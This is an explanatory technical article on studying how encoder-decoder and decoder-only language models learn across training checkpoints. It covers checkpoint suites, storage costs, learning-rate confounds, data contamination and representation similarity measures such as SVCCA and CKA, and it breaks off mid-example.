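# Studying how encoder-decoder and large language models learn: interpretability during training

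## How sequence-to-sequence models learn and why researchers look inside them during training

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that converts one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one or a recording into a transcript. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that start out random. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Most of this research examines finished models, but a smaller line of work compares copies of a model from successive points in its training to find out when its internal mechanisms form, change or disappear.

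Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, which are designed differently from the classic translation system. Tracing a single sentence through each kind of model shows the difference.

### One sentence through an encoder-decoder model

An encoder-decoder model can translate the English sentence "The man sleeps" into the French "L'homme dort". The English text is the source. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The source has three tokens, and so does the translation: "L'", "homme" and "dort". The encoder turns the source into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder uses those vectors to write the output one token at a time.

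Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for each source word, the feature of this design that matters most here. Earlier translation networks had compressed the whole source into one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell sharply on long sentences. Each word's vector carries information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the words around its own position.

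To write the first French token, the decoder computes a score for each source vector, given its own current state. It then turns the three scores into three attention weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the result is 0.5 for "The", 0.4 for "man" and 0.1 for "sleeps". The decoder adds up the source vectors in those proportions:

c = 0.5 h₁ + 0.4 h₂ + 0.1 h₃

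This weighting and combining of the encoder's vectors is called cross-attention. The decoder uses the sum c and its own state to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The figures are invented, but dividing the attention between "The" and "man" is useful because the English article can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the next word. Bahdanau and colleagues show this case, in which their model attended to both words and correctly wrote "l'".

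For the next token the decoder has something else to go on, namely the "L'" that already stands in the output. The part of the output already written is the target prefix. Every prediction therefore depends on the source x and on the prefix, and the probability of a whole translation y is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x)

Suppose that early in training the model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of each probability: 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, or about 4.6 for the sentence. A perfect prediction would cost nothing. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 30,000-word vocabulary that Bahdanau and colleagues used would pay about 10.3 for every single word. (A real system also has to predict where the sentence ends, which adds a fourth term.)

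The training algorithm then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. It adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts the next batch. Bahdanau and colleagues used batches of 80 sentences and trained each model for about five days. The algorithm can calculate gradients through cross-attention, so it adjusts the encoder's weights too. The network learns that "homme" corresponds to "man" without being given that pairing, because the correspondence makes the French words easier to predict.

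The word "weight" confusingly refers to two things here. The network computes attention weights afresh for each sentence, while the model's weights carry over from one sentence to the next and change only through training.

### Reference prefixes and the model's own output

In training, the target prefix comes from the human translation, called the reference. Even if the model's best guess for the first token was "Le", the next prediction starts from the correct "L'". This method, called teacher forcing, keeps the model's mistakes out of the training examples, and in many modern networks it lets the computer process every position of the sentence at once.

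Unlike training, generation has no reference translation to supply the prefix, so the model has to continue from its own earlier output. If it has written "Le", it must continue a prefix that a human translator would not have produced, and one error can lead to others. Bahdanau and colleagues generated translations with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

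This distinction matters when researchers compare copies of a model saved at different points in training. With reference prefixes, every copy gets the same input, so any difference in the predictions comes from the weights. If each copy writes freely, the outputs soon diverge, and after a few words the copies are no longer predicting the same thing. However, testing with reference prefixes can overstate the ability of a model that predicts well from a correct prefix but makes mistakes when it has to continue from its own output.

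### Decoder-only models, and who still uses an encoder

Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder. A decoder-only model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, with the same loss as above. It can still translate if the source and target are placed in a single sequence. For example, given "The man sleeps" followed by a separator or an instruction, the model continues the text with "L'homme dort".

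*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the contrast in terms of attention. In the paper's Transformer encoder-decoder models, one attention mechanism relates source tokens to each other, another relates target tokens to each other, and cross-attention connects target to source. A decoder-only model does all of this with self-attention alone, which usually lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "The" therefore contains nothing about "man", which comes later, although the model can attend to both positions by the time it writes "L'". The older encoder-decoder design makes it easier to study how a model uses its source, because everything the decoder receives from the source arrives through cross-attention.

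Zhang and colleagues attribute the field's shift away from encoder-decoder language models mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models rather than to any incapacity of the encoder-decoder design. They trained both designs from scratch at five sizes between about 150 million and 8 billion parameters (weights). For a given amount of training computation, the decoder-only models almost always did better. Part of the reason may be that they learned to predict nearly every token in their 1.6 trillion tokens of text, whereas the encoder-decoder models took half of each passage as input and learned to predict only the other half. After instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as requests, the encoder-decoder models caught up on a set of tasks that included English–German and English–Chinese translation, and they were more efficient to run. The largest models tested are small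 by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen at the scale of the leading systems.

New encoder-decoder text models still appear. Google's *T5Gemma 2*, released in December 2025, accepts images as well as text and comes in three sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. However, it is awkward for studying how models learn. Google started from the weights of a decoder-only model instead of random numbers, and merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one layer, so cross-attention is no longer a separate part.

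Speech recognition models still use encoders. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) classifies the open speech models on a public ranking as of 27 March 2026. Of 78 entries, 32 had a Transformer decoder and 12 had a decoder taken from a large language model. Most of the others used lighter methods that turn the encoder's output into text without either kind of decoder. The most accurate model on that date was an encoder-decoder system with cross-attention, built by Cohere (2026), with more than 90% of its 2 billion parameters in the encoder. By 4 September, according to *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026), a speech language model ranked first for accuracy. Models of this type typically join an audio encoder to a pretrained language model.

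### The vocabulary of a training run

A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised one. The vector a layer produces for a token in its context is called a representation. Each layer has several attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel, each with its own weights and attention pattern. Zhang and colleagues' largest decoder-only model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its encoder-decoder counterpart has 14 encoder layers and 14 decoder layers.

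A step is one update of the weights from one batch of examples, and an epoch is one complete pass through the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps. For the decoder-only model, each step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4 million tokens. The whole run covered roughly 1.6 epochs, so the model processed most of its text only once or twice. Translation systems often pass over a smaller corpus many times, so the two kinds of model can differ in how often they have processed each example by the halfway point of training.

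A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one training step. Checkpoints take up storage, so teams usually keep only some of them. Measuring the same quantity at each checkpoint gives a learning trajectory. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights.

### What a finished model can conceal

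The most familiar learning trajectory is the loss curve, which usually descends smoothly and reveals little about what the model is learning at any moment. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, points out that each point on the curve averages over many contexts, so a single number combines the effects of grammar, word meaning and word frequency. He describes how Tyler Chang and co-authors separated some of these effects by comparing small decoder-only models at each checkpoint with n-gram models, which predict a word by counting how often it follows the preceding one, two or more words. Around step 1,000, the networks most resembled a plain table of word frequencies. The resemblance then peaked for two-word sequences, and later for three, four and five in turn. A network therefore predicts words differently early in training than it does later, and some of what it learns early may remain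 after it stops being useful.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies training dynamics, argues that researchers who look only at a finished network wrongly assign purposes to the tidy structures they find. She compares them to Europeans who once admired the nesting bird that fed a cuckoo chick as a generous host, though the cuckoo's evolutionary history shows that the bird was being tricked. A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, useful early in training but no longer used. It may be a by-product of training that never did anything. Or it may have been needed for something else to develop, as light-sensitive cells had to exist before a complex eye could.

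Her discussion of syntax shows how hard the problem can be. In some language models, words that are close together in the grammatical tree of a sentence also have similar representations. This may be because the model organises sentences hierarchically, or it may be due to frequency alone, since grammatical neighbours often occur together. The final weights are consistent with both explanations. Observations from training favour the hierarchical one, at least for some models, which encode local information first and learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

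Selective neurons, studied outside language, are the clearest case of a misread structure. Each responds to one output class, so they seem to show what a network is doing. In 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that this selectivity harmed performance. Two years later Ranadive and colleagues explained why: the neurons were a leftover from early training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Position*.

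Biderman and colleagues build a larger research programme on such cases. They want a science of training that gives researchers three increasingly demanding abilities: to predict a model's properties before its run ends, to redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They object to the habit of accepting whatever model training produces and patching its faults afterwards. Their example concerns memorisation. The team behind Pythia, a public set of language models with many checkpoints, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods did find one.

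This position paper's best evidence for prediction is scaling laws, which forecast a model's final loss quite accurately from its size and computing budget. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the laws are curves fitted to earlier runs, and the authors concede that a fitted curve can predict without explaining anything. This leaves them with one solid success at prediction and little theory behind it. They have an easier time answering other critics. They reply to engineers who find that trial and error works well enough that its lessons often fail to carry over to the next scale. They tell safety researchers who cannot wait for a theory that patches are often necessary and that studying training would complement them.

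### Two aims, and the case for testing the finished model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two projects that both count as "studying development". In the first, researchers try to explain development itself, including why models acquire abilities in a particular order and why a mechanism forms when it does. In the second, they study development to understand the finished model. The standards of evidence differ because the goals do. A careful record of when a structure appears can be a good result for the first project but contribute very little to the second.

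Trott gives an example of the instrumental use from joint work with Rivière on ambiguous words in decoder-only Pythia models. "Lamb" means one thing in "marinated lamb" and another in "friendly lamb", and the models began to separate such senses at around step 1,000. At the same time, two of the four attention heads in one layer of the smallest model began to attend to the disambiguating word. To test whether these heads contributed to the ability, the researchers disabled them at every checkpoint and found that the model separated the senses less well than when they disabled random heads. Disabling them did no harm at the earliest checkpoints, as expected, because the model could not yet separate the senses. In larger models, other heads seemed to do some of the same work, and disabling any single head mattered less.

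An even simpler use of training history is to examine the network at step zero, before it has learned anything. Biderman and colleagues note that some popular interpretability methods produce plausible-looking results on networks with random weights. If a method finds meaningful structure in an untrained network, the same finding in the trained network deserves little trust.

One objection to studying a model's training history is that researchers can experiment directly on the finished model, without earlier checkpoints. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains the standard experiment, activation patching, with facts about landmarks. Researchers run a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and record the output of one internal component. They then run the model on a prompt about the Colosseum and replace that component's output with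 the recorded one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component plays a causal role in recalling the location. Researchers can also disable a component, as Rivière and Trott did, to test whether the model needs it.

The sceptic is largely right about questions of what a component does now. Saphra herself accepts that causal claims need interventions and that watching a model train cannot replace them. The research on selective neurons also supports the sceptic, since researchers knew that selectivity hurt performance two years before anyone traced it to early training. Saphra objects that an intervention can push a network into internal states that did not occur in training, where its behaviour may be erratic and misleading. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to interventions on earlier checkpoints.

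The reply doesn't work for questions about how an ability arose. Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a component in the final model shows, at most, that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint. To establish that the ability arose because the component formed, researchers have to interfere with the component's formation during training and see whether the ability arrives late, early or not at all.

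## Choosing the model, the checkpoints and the text to test on

To study how a component forms, a researcher needs copies of the model from before, during and after its formation, and text on which to compare them. This means saving some extra files for a small translation model, but for a large language model, the size of the weights and the corpus determines much of the study's design.

### What it costs to keep a training run

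Most laboratories store a finished weight as a 16-bit (2-byte) number. A model with 7 billion weights then takes up 14 GB, and 150 checkpoints take up 2.1 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

Checkpoints take up much more storage if they are to be used to resume training. The training algorithm keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, known as the optimizer state, and a faithful restart needs them. For GPT-NeoX-20B, a decoder-only model with 20 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, a full checkpoint takes 268 GB, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. That is about 13 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for the weights alone. EleutherAI saved 150 checkpoints of this model, which would come to 6 TB as bare weights and 40 TB with optimizer states. The group was still working out how to distribute the checkpoints and asked interested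 researchers to get in touch.

Activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, are a bigger problem than weights. Suppose a representation has 4,096 dimensions and the model has 32 layers. Each token then produces

4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes,

or about a quarter of a megabyte. For 100 million tokens that makes 26 TB at one checkpoint and 3.9 petabytes at 150. A sample of 100 million tokens isn't extravagant, either. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, mention two earlier studies that sampled activations from 400 million and 800 million tokens.

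Sampling reduces the total. Keeping four layers instead of 32 cuts the 26 TB to 3.3 TB, and keeping 1 million tokens instead of 100 million cuts that to 33 GB per checkpoint. Saving 32 checkpoints instead of 150 then takes about 1 TB. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, sampled even fewer tokens, 10,000 in each of ten languages, which comes to about 2 GB per layer for their widest model at 4 bytes per number. Computing time was also a constraint, because one of their measures requires finding each token's nearest neighbours among all the others, so ten times as many tokens would take a hundred times as long.

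Whether a small sample is enough depends on the question. A million random tokens usually give a precise enough average. But a word that occurs once in a million tokens will appear about 100 times in a sample of 100 million and perhaps once in a sample of one million, so researchers studying rare words have to choose their tokens deliberately. Measuring only some layers carries a similar risk, since a change confined to layer 13 won't show in layers 8 and 16. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring every layer on a few thousand tokens before choosing which to study, which takes little compute.

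Researchers can avoid storing activations in two ways. One is to compute the desired measure as the model runs and discard everything else, though each new measure then requires running every checkpoint again. The other is to study the weights directly, as He and colleagues did with the matrix that turns the last layer's representation into a score for each vocabulary item. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this matrix holds 50,304 × 2,048 numbers, so 32 copies at 4 bytes per number take only 13 GB, and extracting them requires no text.

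### Public suites of checkpoints

Few research groups can afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model just to study its checkpoints, so most depend on checkpoints that others release. *Amuro and Char* noted in 2024 that only a small subset of large language models came with intermediate checkpoints, and asked developers to release more.

Pythia remains the usual choice for studying early training. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended it with 45 new runs, nine new seeds for each of its five smallest sizes, and released about 7,000 further checkpoints. For later training, researchers can use newer and larger models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues) used OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, a Swiss family of models, because both come with their training data and a detailed set of checkpoints. BLOOM, which Holmström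 and colleagues studied, is an older model trained on 46 natural languages. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch but examined only the end of each run, because of an issue with learning rates.

All five suites are decoder-only.

| Suite | Sizes | Checkpoints and their spacing | Training data | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per model: step 0, powers of two up to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | Public | Public |
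| OLMo | 7 billion (OLMo 2, among others); 7 and 32 billion (OLMo 3) | OLMo 2 7B: from step 150 onwards; OLMo 3: hundreds, but none between steps 0 and 1,000 | Public | Unconfirmed |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | More than 40 per model | Public | Unconfirmed |
| BLOOM | 560 million to 7.1 billion | 8 per model, mostly 50,000 to 100,000 steps apart | Language proportions public; access to the full text unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
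| EvoLM | 1 and 4 billion | Endpoints of separate runs, with budgets that double from 10 to 320 billion tokens | Public | Training pipeline public; exact order unconfirmed |

The last column matters for any study that needs to know which text a model had processed by a given step. A researcher planning such a study should first try to rebuild a single batch.

A large, open and well-documented suite may still lack checkpoints at the steps a study needs. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out BLOOM because its first checkpoints probably came after the change under study. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) used BLOOM, but its checkpoints were too far apart for the finer analysis, so the team trained a model of about 257 million parameters on 16 languages and saved it at powers of two and every 5,000 steps. A study by He and colleagues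 needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, and they considered nine other suites before choosing Pythia and OLMo 2. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens.

Few training checkpoints are available for encoder-decoder models. The nearest equivalent to Pythia is EleutherAI's *Pile-T5*, a family of encoder-decoder models with a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. According to its model card, *Pile-T5 Large* trained for 2 million steps on roughly 2 trillion tokens, or about 1 million tokens per step. That gives 200 checkpoints, the first of them after some 10 billion tokens. By then a Pythia model has passed step 4,700, and its earliest changes are over. If encoder-decoder models develop on a similar timescale, Pile-T5's checkpoints miss the start of that development. Pile-T5 also learned to fill in missing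 stretches of text, which is a different task from translation. *UL2* (2022) came with three checkpoints of a 20-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model, at 1.87, 2.05 and 2.65 million steps. The team chose them because they performed well, and all three come too late in training to show anything forming.

No public suite of translation models appears to have dense early checkpoints, so anyone who wants to study how cross-attention forms in a translation system will probably have to train one. The early part of a run takes little compute. EleutherAI has published the scripts for Pile-T5, and its first 10,000 steps are 0.5% of the full run. Someone could repeat only those steps and save checkpoints often, although the weights wouldn't match the original run exactly unless the seed and the computing set-up did. Small decoder-only runs give an idea of the time needed. Training 31-million-parameter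 models on 10 billion tokens took He and colleagues about 21 hours each on one graphics processor, and the GPT-2 models in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* took about 70 hours each for the same amount of text.

### Why early checkpoints are close together

Pythia offers 154 checkpoints per model, and He and colleagues used 32 of them. They fixed the list before starting the analysis, so they couldn't favour checkpoints that happened to show something:

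- 20 before step 10,000: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 9,000
- 4 from step 14,000 to step 34,000
- 8 from step 47,000 to step 143,000

Nearly two thirds of the checkpoints cover the first 7% of training. The study found that the model changed fastest between steps 512 and about 1,600. Evenly spaced checkpoints would have been about 4,600 steps apart, so that whole period would have fallen into the first gap.

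Other work on Pythia points to the same period. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose above chance around step 1,000, across sizes and seeds. The interval between checkpoints doubles each time because early change is fast relative to the training so far. A hundred more steps double the total training at step 100 but add only 0.1% at step 100,000.

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing models. One Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens and one Pile-T5 step about 1 million, so it is safer to space checkpoints by tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* did this for its GPT-2 runs, with ten checkpoints at token counts that doubled from 500,000 to 256 million, then 20 evenly spaced ones up to 10 billion.

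Using sparse checkpoints late in training assumes that nothing brief happens there, but Wen and colleagues found a counterexample. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model arithmetic problems whose worked examples had the answers 1, 2, 3, to see whether it would solve the next problem or continue the count. It got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Without the middle checkpoint, the curve would look flat. Scores on ordinary benchmarks rose smoothly over the same run, so general noise in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the drop. The last eight checkpoints on the list used by He and colleagues are roughly 27 to 29 billion tokens apart, so a similar lapse could fall between them. A short series of closely spaced checkpoints late in the run would show how steady a measure is.

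Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely and confidently anyone can describe an event. Holmström and colleagues report that BLOOM-1b1, with 1.1 billion parameters, went through an abrupt change in how far its representations mix languages. One of their measures rose from 0.13 at step 10,000 to 0.79 at step 100,000. But they used no checkpoints between those steps, a gap that spans 15% of the 600,000 steps they covered, and a steady climb across it would produce the same two values. In SmolLM3, the same measure was already 0.81 at the first checkpoint, so they couldn't observe its rise.

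Checkpoints saved at short intervals don't all need to be tested. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on 27 of the 154 checkpoints in each run: the early powers of two, step 1,000, and every 10,000 steps from 3,000 to 143,000. The others can still be tested later if a curve has a gap in an interesting place.

### Learning-rate changes that look like learning

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and most training runs vary it. In Pythia it rises during the first 1,430 steps (warmup) and then falls along a cosine curve. Both the rise and the fall can change a measurement in ways that look as if the model has learned something new.

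A model with a single weight w shows how. Let the loss be ½w², so that the best value of w is zero. Each batch gives the correct gradient, w, plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the update with learning rate η is

w ← w − η(w + noise).

After many updates, w fluctuates around zero. The average of w² levels off at η / (2 − η), and the average loss is half of that. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the average loss about tenfold, from 0.026 to 0.0025. The loss curve alone doesn't show that w was already centred on the right answer and that only its fluctuations shrank.

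Qi and colleagues raise this problem for real language models. An intermediate checkpoint is saved while the learning rate is still high, so it may perform worse than a model whose schedule ended at that point. In EvoLM they therefore trained a separate model for each amount of text, let the learning rate decay fully every time, and kept only the final weights. This takes a lot of compute. Runs of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 billion tokens add up to 630 billion and produce six models to compare, whereas a single run of 320 billion can produce as many checkpoints as storage allows.

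Their design is right for measuring how good a model becomes after 80 billion tokens, but less suitable for finding out how a particular model acquired a particular component. The six endpoints belong to six different runs, whereas in an ordinary run the later training continues from intermediate weights that have not been through a full learning-rate decay. A forked run is a compromise in which the researcher continues training twice from one checkpoint on the same data, once on the original schedule and once with the learning rate lowered quickly. If a score jumps only in the second branch, the lower rate produced the jump.

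Warmup is harder to rule out, because it ends at step 1,430, within the period of fastest change that He and colleagues found in Pythia (steps 512 to about 1,600). To test whether warmup set the timing, they trained one of their 31-million-parameter models with the warmup halved to 715 steps, and the features they were tracking peaked at the same checkpoint as before. But the test may have been too coarse to detect an effect. In the same experiments, a fourfold increase in the learning rate of the output matrix moved the peak by just one checkpoint. Halving a linear warmup only doubles the rate during the early steps, so the peak could have shifted by too little to show up at a different checkpoint. Each condition also had only one run.

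Comparing training methods early in training can be misleading. In these runs, after 270 million tokens, the model with the faster output matrix had a loss 1.2 nats lower than the baseline's, a very large margin. (A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.) By the end of training, the losses of all the models were within 0.06 nats of each other.

Changes in the data can mislead in the same way. SmolLM3 was trained in three stages, each with a different mixture of text. Holmström and colleagues saw the zone of strong language mixing grow from 22 layers to 30 in the last stage, which concentrated on reasoning. Because the amount of training and the mixture of text changed together, the trajectory can't separate their effects. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only checkpoints from general pretraining, where the text comes from one shuffled pool. *Amuro and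 Char* likewise used only models with a single training stage.

### Test text when the corpus is enormous

Saving one checkpoint per epoch is natural for translation systems, which train for many epochs, but for Pythia it would produce only the finished model. According to a copy of EleutherAI's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, each Pythia model processed 299.9 billion tokens, just under one epoch of the Pile, a public collection of English documents. Step 1,000 comes less than 1% of the way through that epoch.

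One advantage of a single pass is that every batch is new to the model, so the training loss, which the algorithm computes before it updates the weights, is close to the loss on unseen text. Duplicates make this somewhat less true. EleutherAI also trained a second set of Pythia models on a deduplicated Pile, which has only 207 billion tokens, so nearly a third of the original was repeated material. A passage that a researcher withholds may well have a copy elsewhere in the corpus.

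The deduplicated models went through their smaller corpus about one and a half times. At 2.1 million tokens per step, they finished the first pass through its 207 billion tokens near step 99,000. After that, the training loss no longer measures performance on new text, and any change that appears around that step could be due to the repeated data.

Overlap between test and training text is especially harmful in a study of learning, because it not only inflates a finished model's score but can also make a gradual change across checkpoints look abrupt. If the batch at step 60,000 contains a copy of a test passage, the loss on that passage may drop there, and the curve will look as if the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

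When the data order is known, researchers can use this problem to study learning. EleutherAI released Pythia's tokenized data with a script that rebuilds the sequence of batches, according to a copy of the project page on GitHub. A researcher can take the passages scheduled for step 60,000, which earlier checkpoints had not yet processed, and measure the loss on them before and after that step. Comparing them with similar passages from the end of the run separates the effect of exposure from general improvement. However, a list of passages made for one seed doesn't work for another. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences, so each seed produces sequences that occur in no other run. They therefore released the shuffled data for each seed.

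To find overlaps, researchers have to search hundreds of billions of tokens. Scanning the whole corpus for every test sentence would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. A common kind is the suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, about 38 times for 300 billion positions. At 2 bytes per token and 5 per position, the index takes up 2.1 TB, as much as 150 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model.

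OLMoTrace, one of the tools that Barez and colleagues cover, searches for the longest stretches of a model's output that also occur word for word in its training data. Such a search can prove that a passage was in the corpus, but not that its content was absent, because paraphrases and translations won't match. For a translation test, it is worth searching for the source sentence, the reference translation and the two together, because a model trained on only the English side has not been given the sentence matched with its translation.

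Holmström and colleagues tested their models on 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages from FLORES-200, a set of parallel sentences published in 2022. The set would also suit encoder-decoder models, since every sentence has reference translations that can serve as the fixed target prefix. However, any web crawl made after its publication may include it. By contrast, He and colleagues mostly built their own prompts from templates, such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which "are" is right and "is" is wrong. With two possible answers and equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a rise above that is easy to recognise. Templates make it less likely that a model is copying from its training data, but the text is more uniform than what people normally write.

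### Duplicate checkpoints in BLOOM

A checkpoint's label can also be wrong. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they examined formed five pairs of byte-identical files, with each pair labelled as two different steps of the same model. They could not tell which label was correct, so they excluded all 10 and worked with the remaining 30.

| Model | Steps with identical files |
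|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 250,000 and 300,000 |
| BLOOM-3B | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 100,000 and 200,000 |

The pair in the smallest model is the most misleading. Comparing steps 10,000 and 500,000 would show perfect agreement, and a researcher who didn't know this could conclude that the model had finished developing almost at once. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost four of its eight checkpoints, including both early ones.

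Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents, reveals identical files. It won't reveal a file that is unique but belongs to another step, or one that is damaged. The best check for those is to run each checkpoint on the same text and see whether its loss fits between its neighbours'. He and colleagues noticed a similar anomaly in Pythia-1B, where the output matrix at step 116,000 didn't fit the pattern of the checkpoints around it. Both their feature dictionary and plain interpolation between neighbouring weights reconstructed it unusually badly, which means that the anomaly was in the checkpoint and not in their method. A spike at a single checkpoint should count as a possible file problem until the neighbouring checkpoints show the same thing.

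### Checklist for a run that can still be instrumented

A team that hasn't started training can avoid most of these difficulties cheaply.

- **Save early and often.** Keep step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then evenly spaced checkpoints. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the first 11 files take up 154 GB.
- **Add checkpoints around planned changes.** These include the end of warmup, any change in the data mixture and the start of a second epoch. Add one closely spaced burst late in the run.
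- **Keep the optimizer state at a few points.** Without it, nobody can fork the run faithfully later. At about 13 bytes per weight, ten full checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take up a little under 1 TB.
- **Log the conditions with each checkpoint.** Record the learning rate, the batch size, the number of tokens processed, the data stage and the numerical precision. EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B in a different 16-bit format from the other sizes after a loss spike that it couldn't repair, which is easy to overlook when comparing sizes.
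- **Save the order of the data.** Store the shuffled index or the exact batches, and confirm that a script can rebuild one of them.
- **Withhold the test text before training.** Search the corpus for copies and remove them. For a translation model, check source and reference both separately and as pairs.
- **Fix the test set and the measurements.** Use the same sentences at every checkpoint, with reference prefixes where the model translates, and store the loss for each token so that later questions don't require another run.
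- **Verify each file as it is written.** Compute a checksum, reload the checkpoint and confirm that it reproduces the loss in the training log.
- **Rehearse on a small model.** A run of a day or so will show whether the spacing catches the changes of interest, and a second seed will show whether their timing is stable.

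## Comparing a model's representations between checkpoints

To measure how much a layer has changed between two saved checkpoints, a researcher can run both on the same test text. Each checkpoint produces a table of numbers for that layer, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Subtracting one table from the other is a poor comparison because, if training has rotated the layer's representations and adjusted the next layer to match, every number can differ even though the model's output is the same. Runs with different seeds are even harder to compare, since dimension 17 in one run has no particular relation to dimension 17 in the other. Researchers therefore use measures that ignore certain kinds of difference, and the result depends heavily on which kinds a measure ignores.

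### SVCCA step by step

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis for this purpose. It has four steps:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same n tokens, record one layer's representations and subtract each column's average. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with n rows each. In an encoder-decoder model, the rows for an encoder layer are source tokens. The rows for a decoder layer are target tokens, and both checkpoints need the same reference prefixes.
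2. Reduce each matrix by singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the representations vary most. Keep just enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.
3. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to what remains. CCA looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller matrix has no directions left.
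4. Average the correlations:

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

Here k is the number of directions in the smaller of the two reduced matrices. A score of 1 means every direction kept in the smaller matrix has an exact counterpart in the other, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

Raghu and colleagues justify the second step with an example. Suppose one layer has 50 directions and another has 200, of which 50 match the first layer exactly. CCA gives the same correlations whether the other 150 directions are noise or useful information. Discarding low-variance directions distinguishes the two cases, as long as the noise has low variance and the useful information doesn't.

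### Linear CKA and a worked example

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as an alternative. It compares how the two checkpoints arrange the tokens relative to one another. Within each checkpoint, the dot product of two tokens' vectors serves as a measure of how similar they are, and CKA measures how well the two sets of dot products agree. The linear version has a convenient formula that avoids listing all the pairs:

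CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose two checkpoints each represent the same four tokens in two dimensions. Checkpoint A places them at (½, ½), (½, −½), (−½, ½) and (−½, −½), the corners of a square. The two columns of coordinates are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles. Checkpoint B multiplies the first coordinate by ten, so the tokens lie at (5, ½), (5, −½), (−5, ½) and (−5, −½).

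The canonical correlations are both 1, because multiplying a column by ten doesn't change its correlation with anything. For CKA, the matrix YᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries add up to 101. XᵀX has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 100 and 1:

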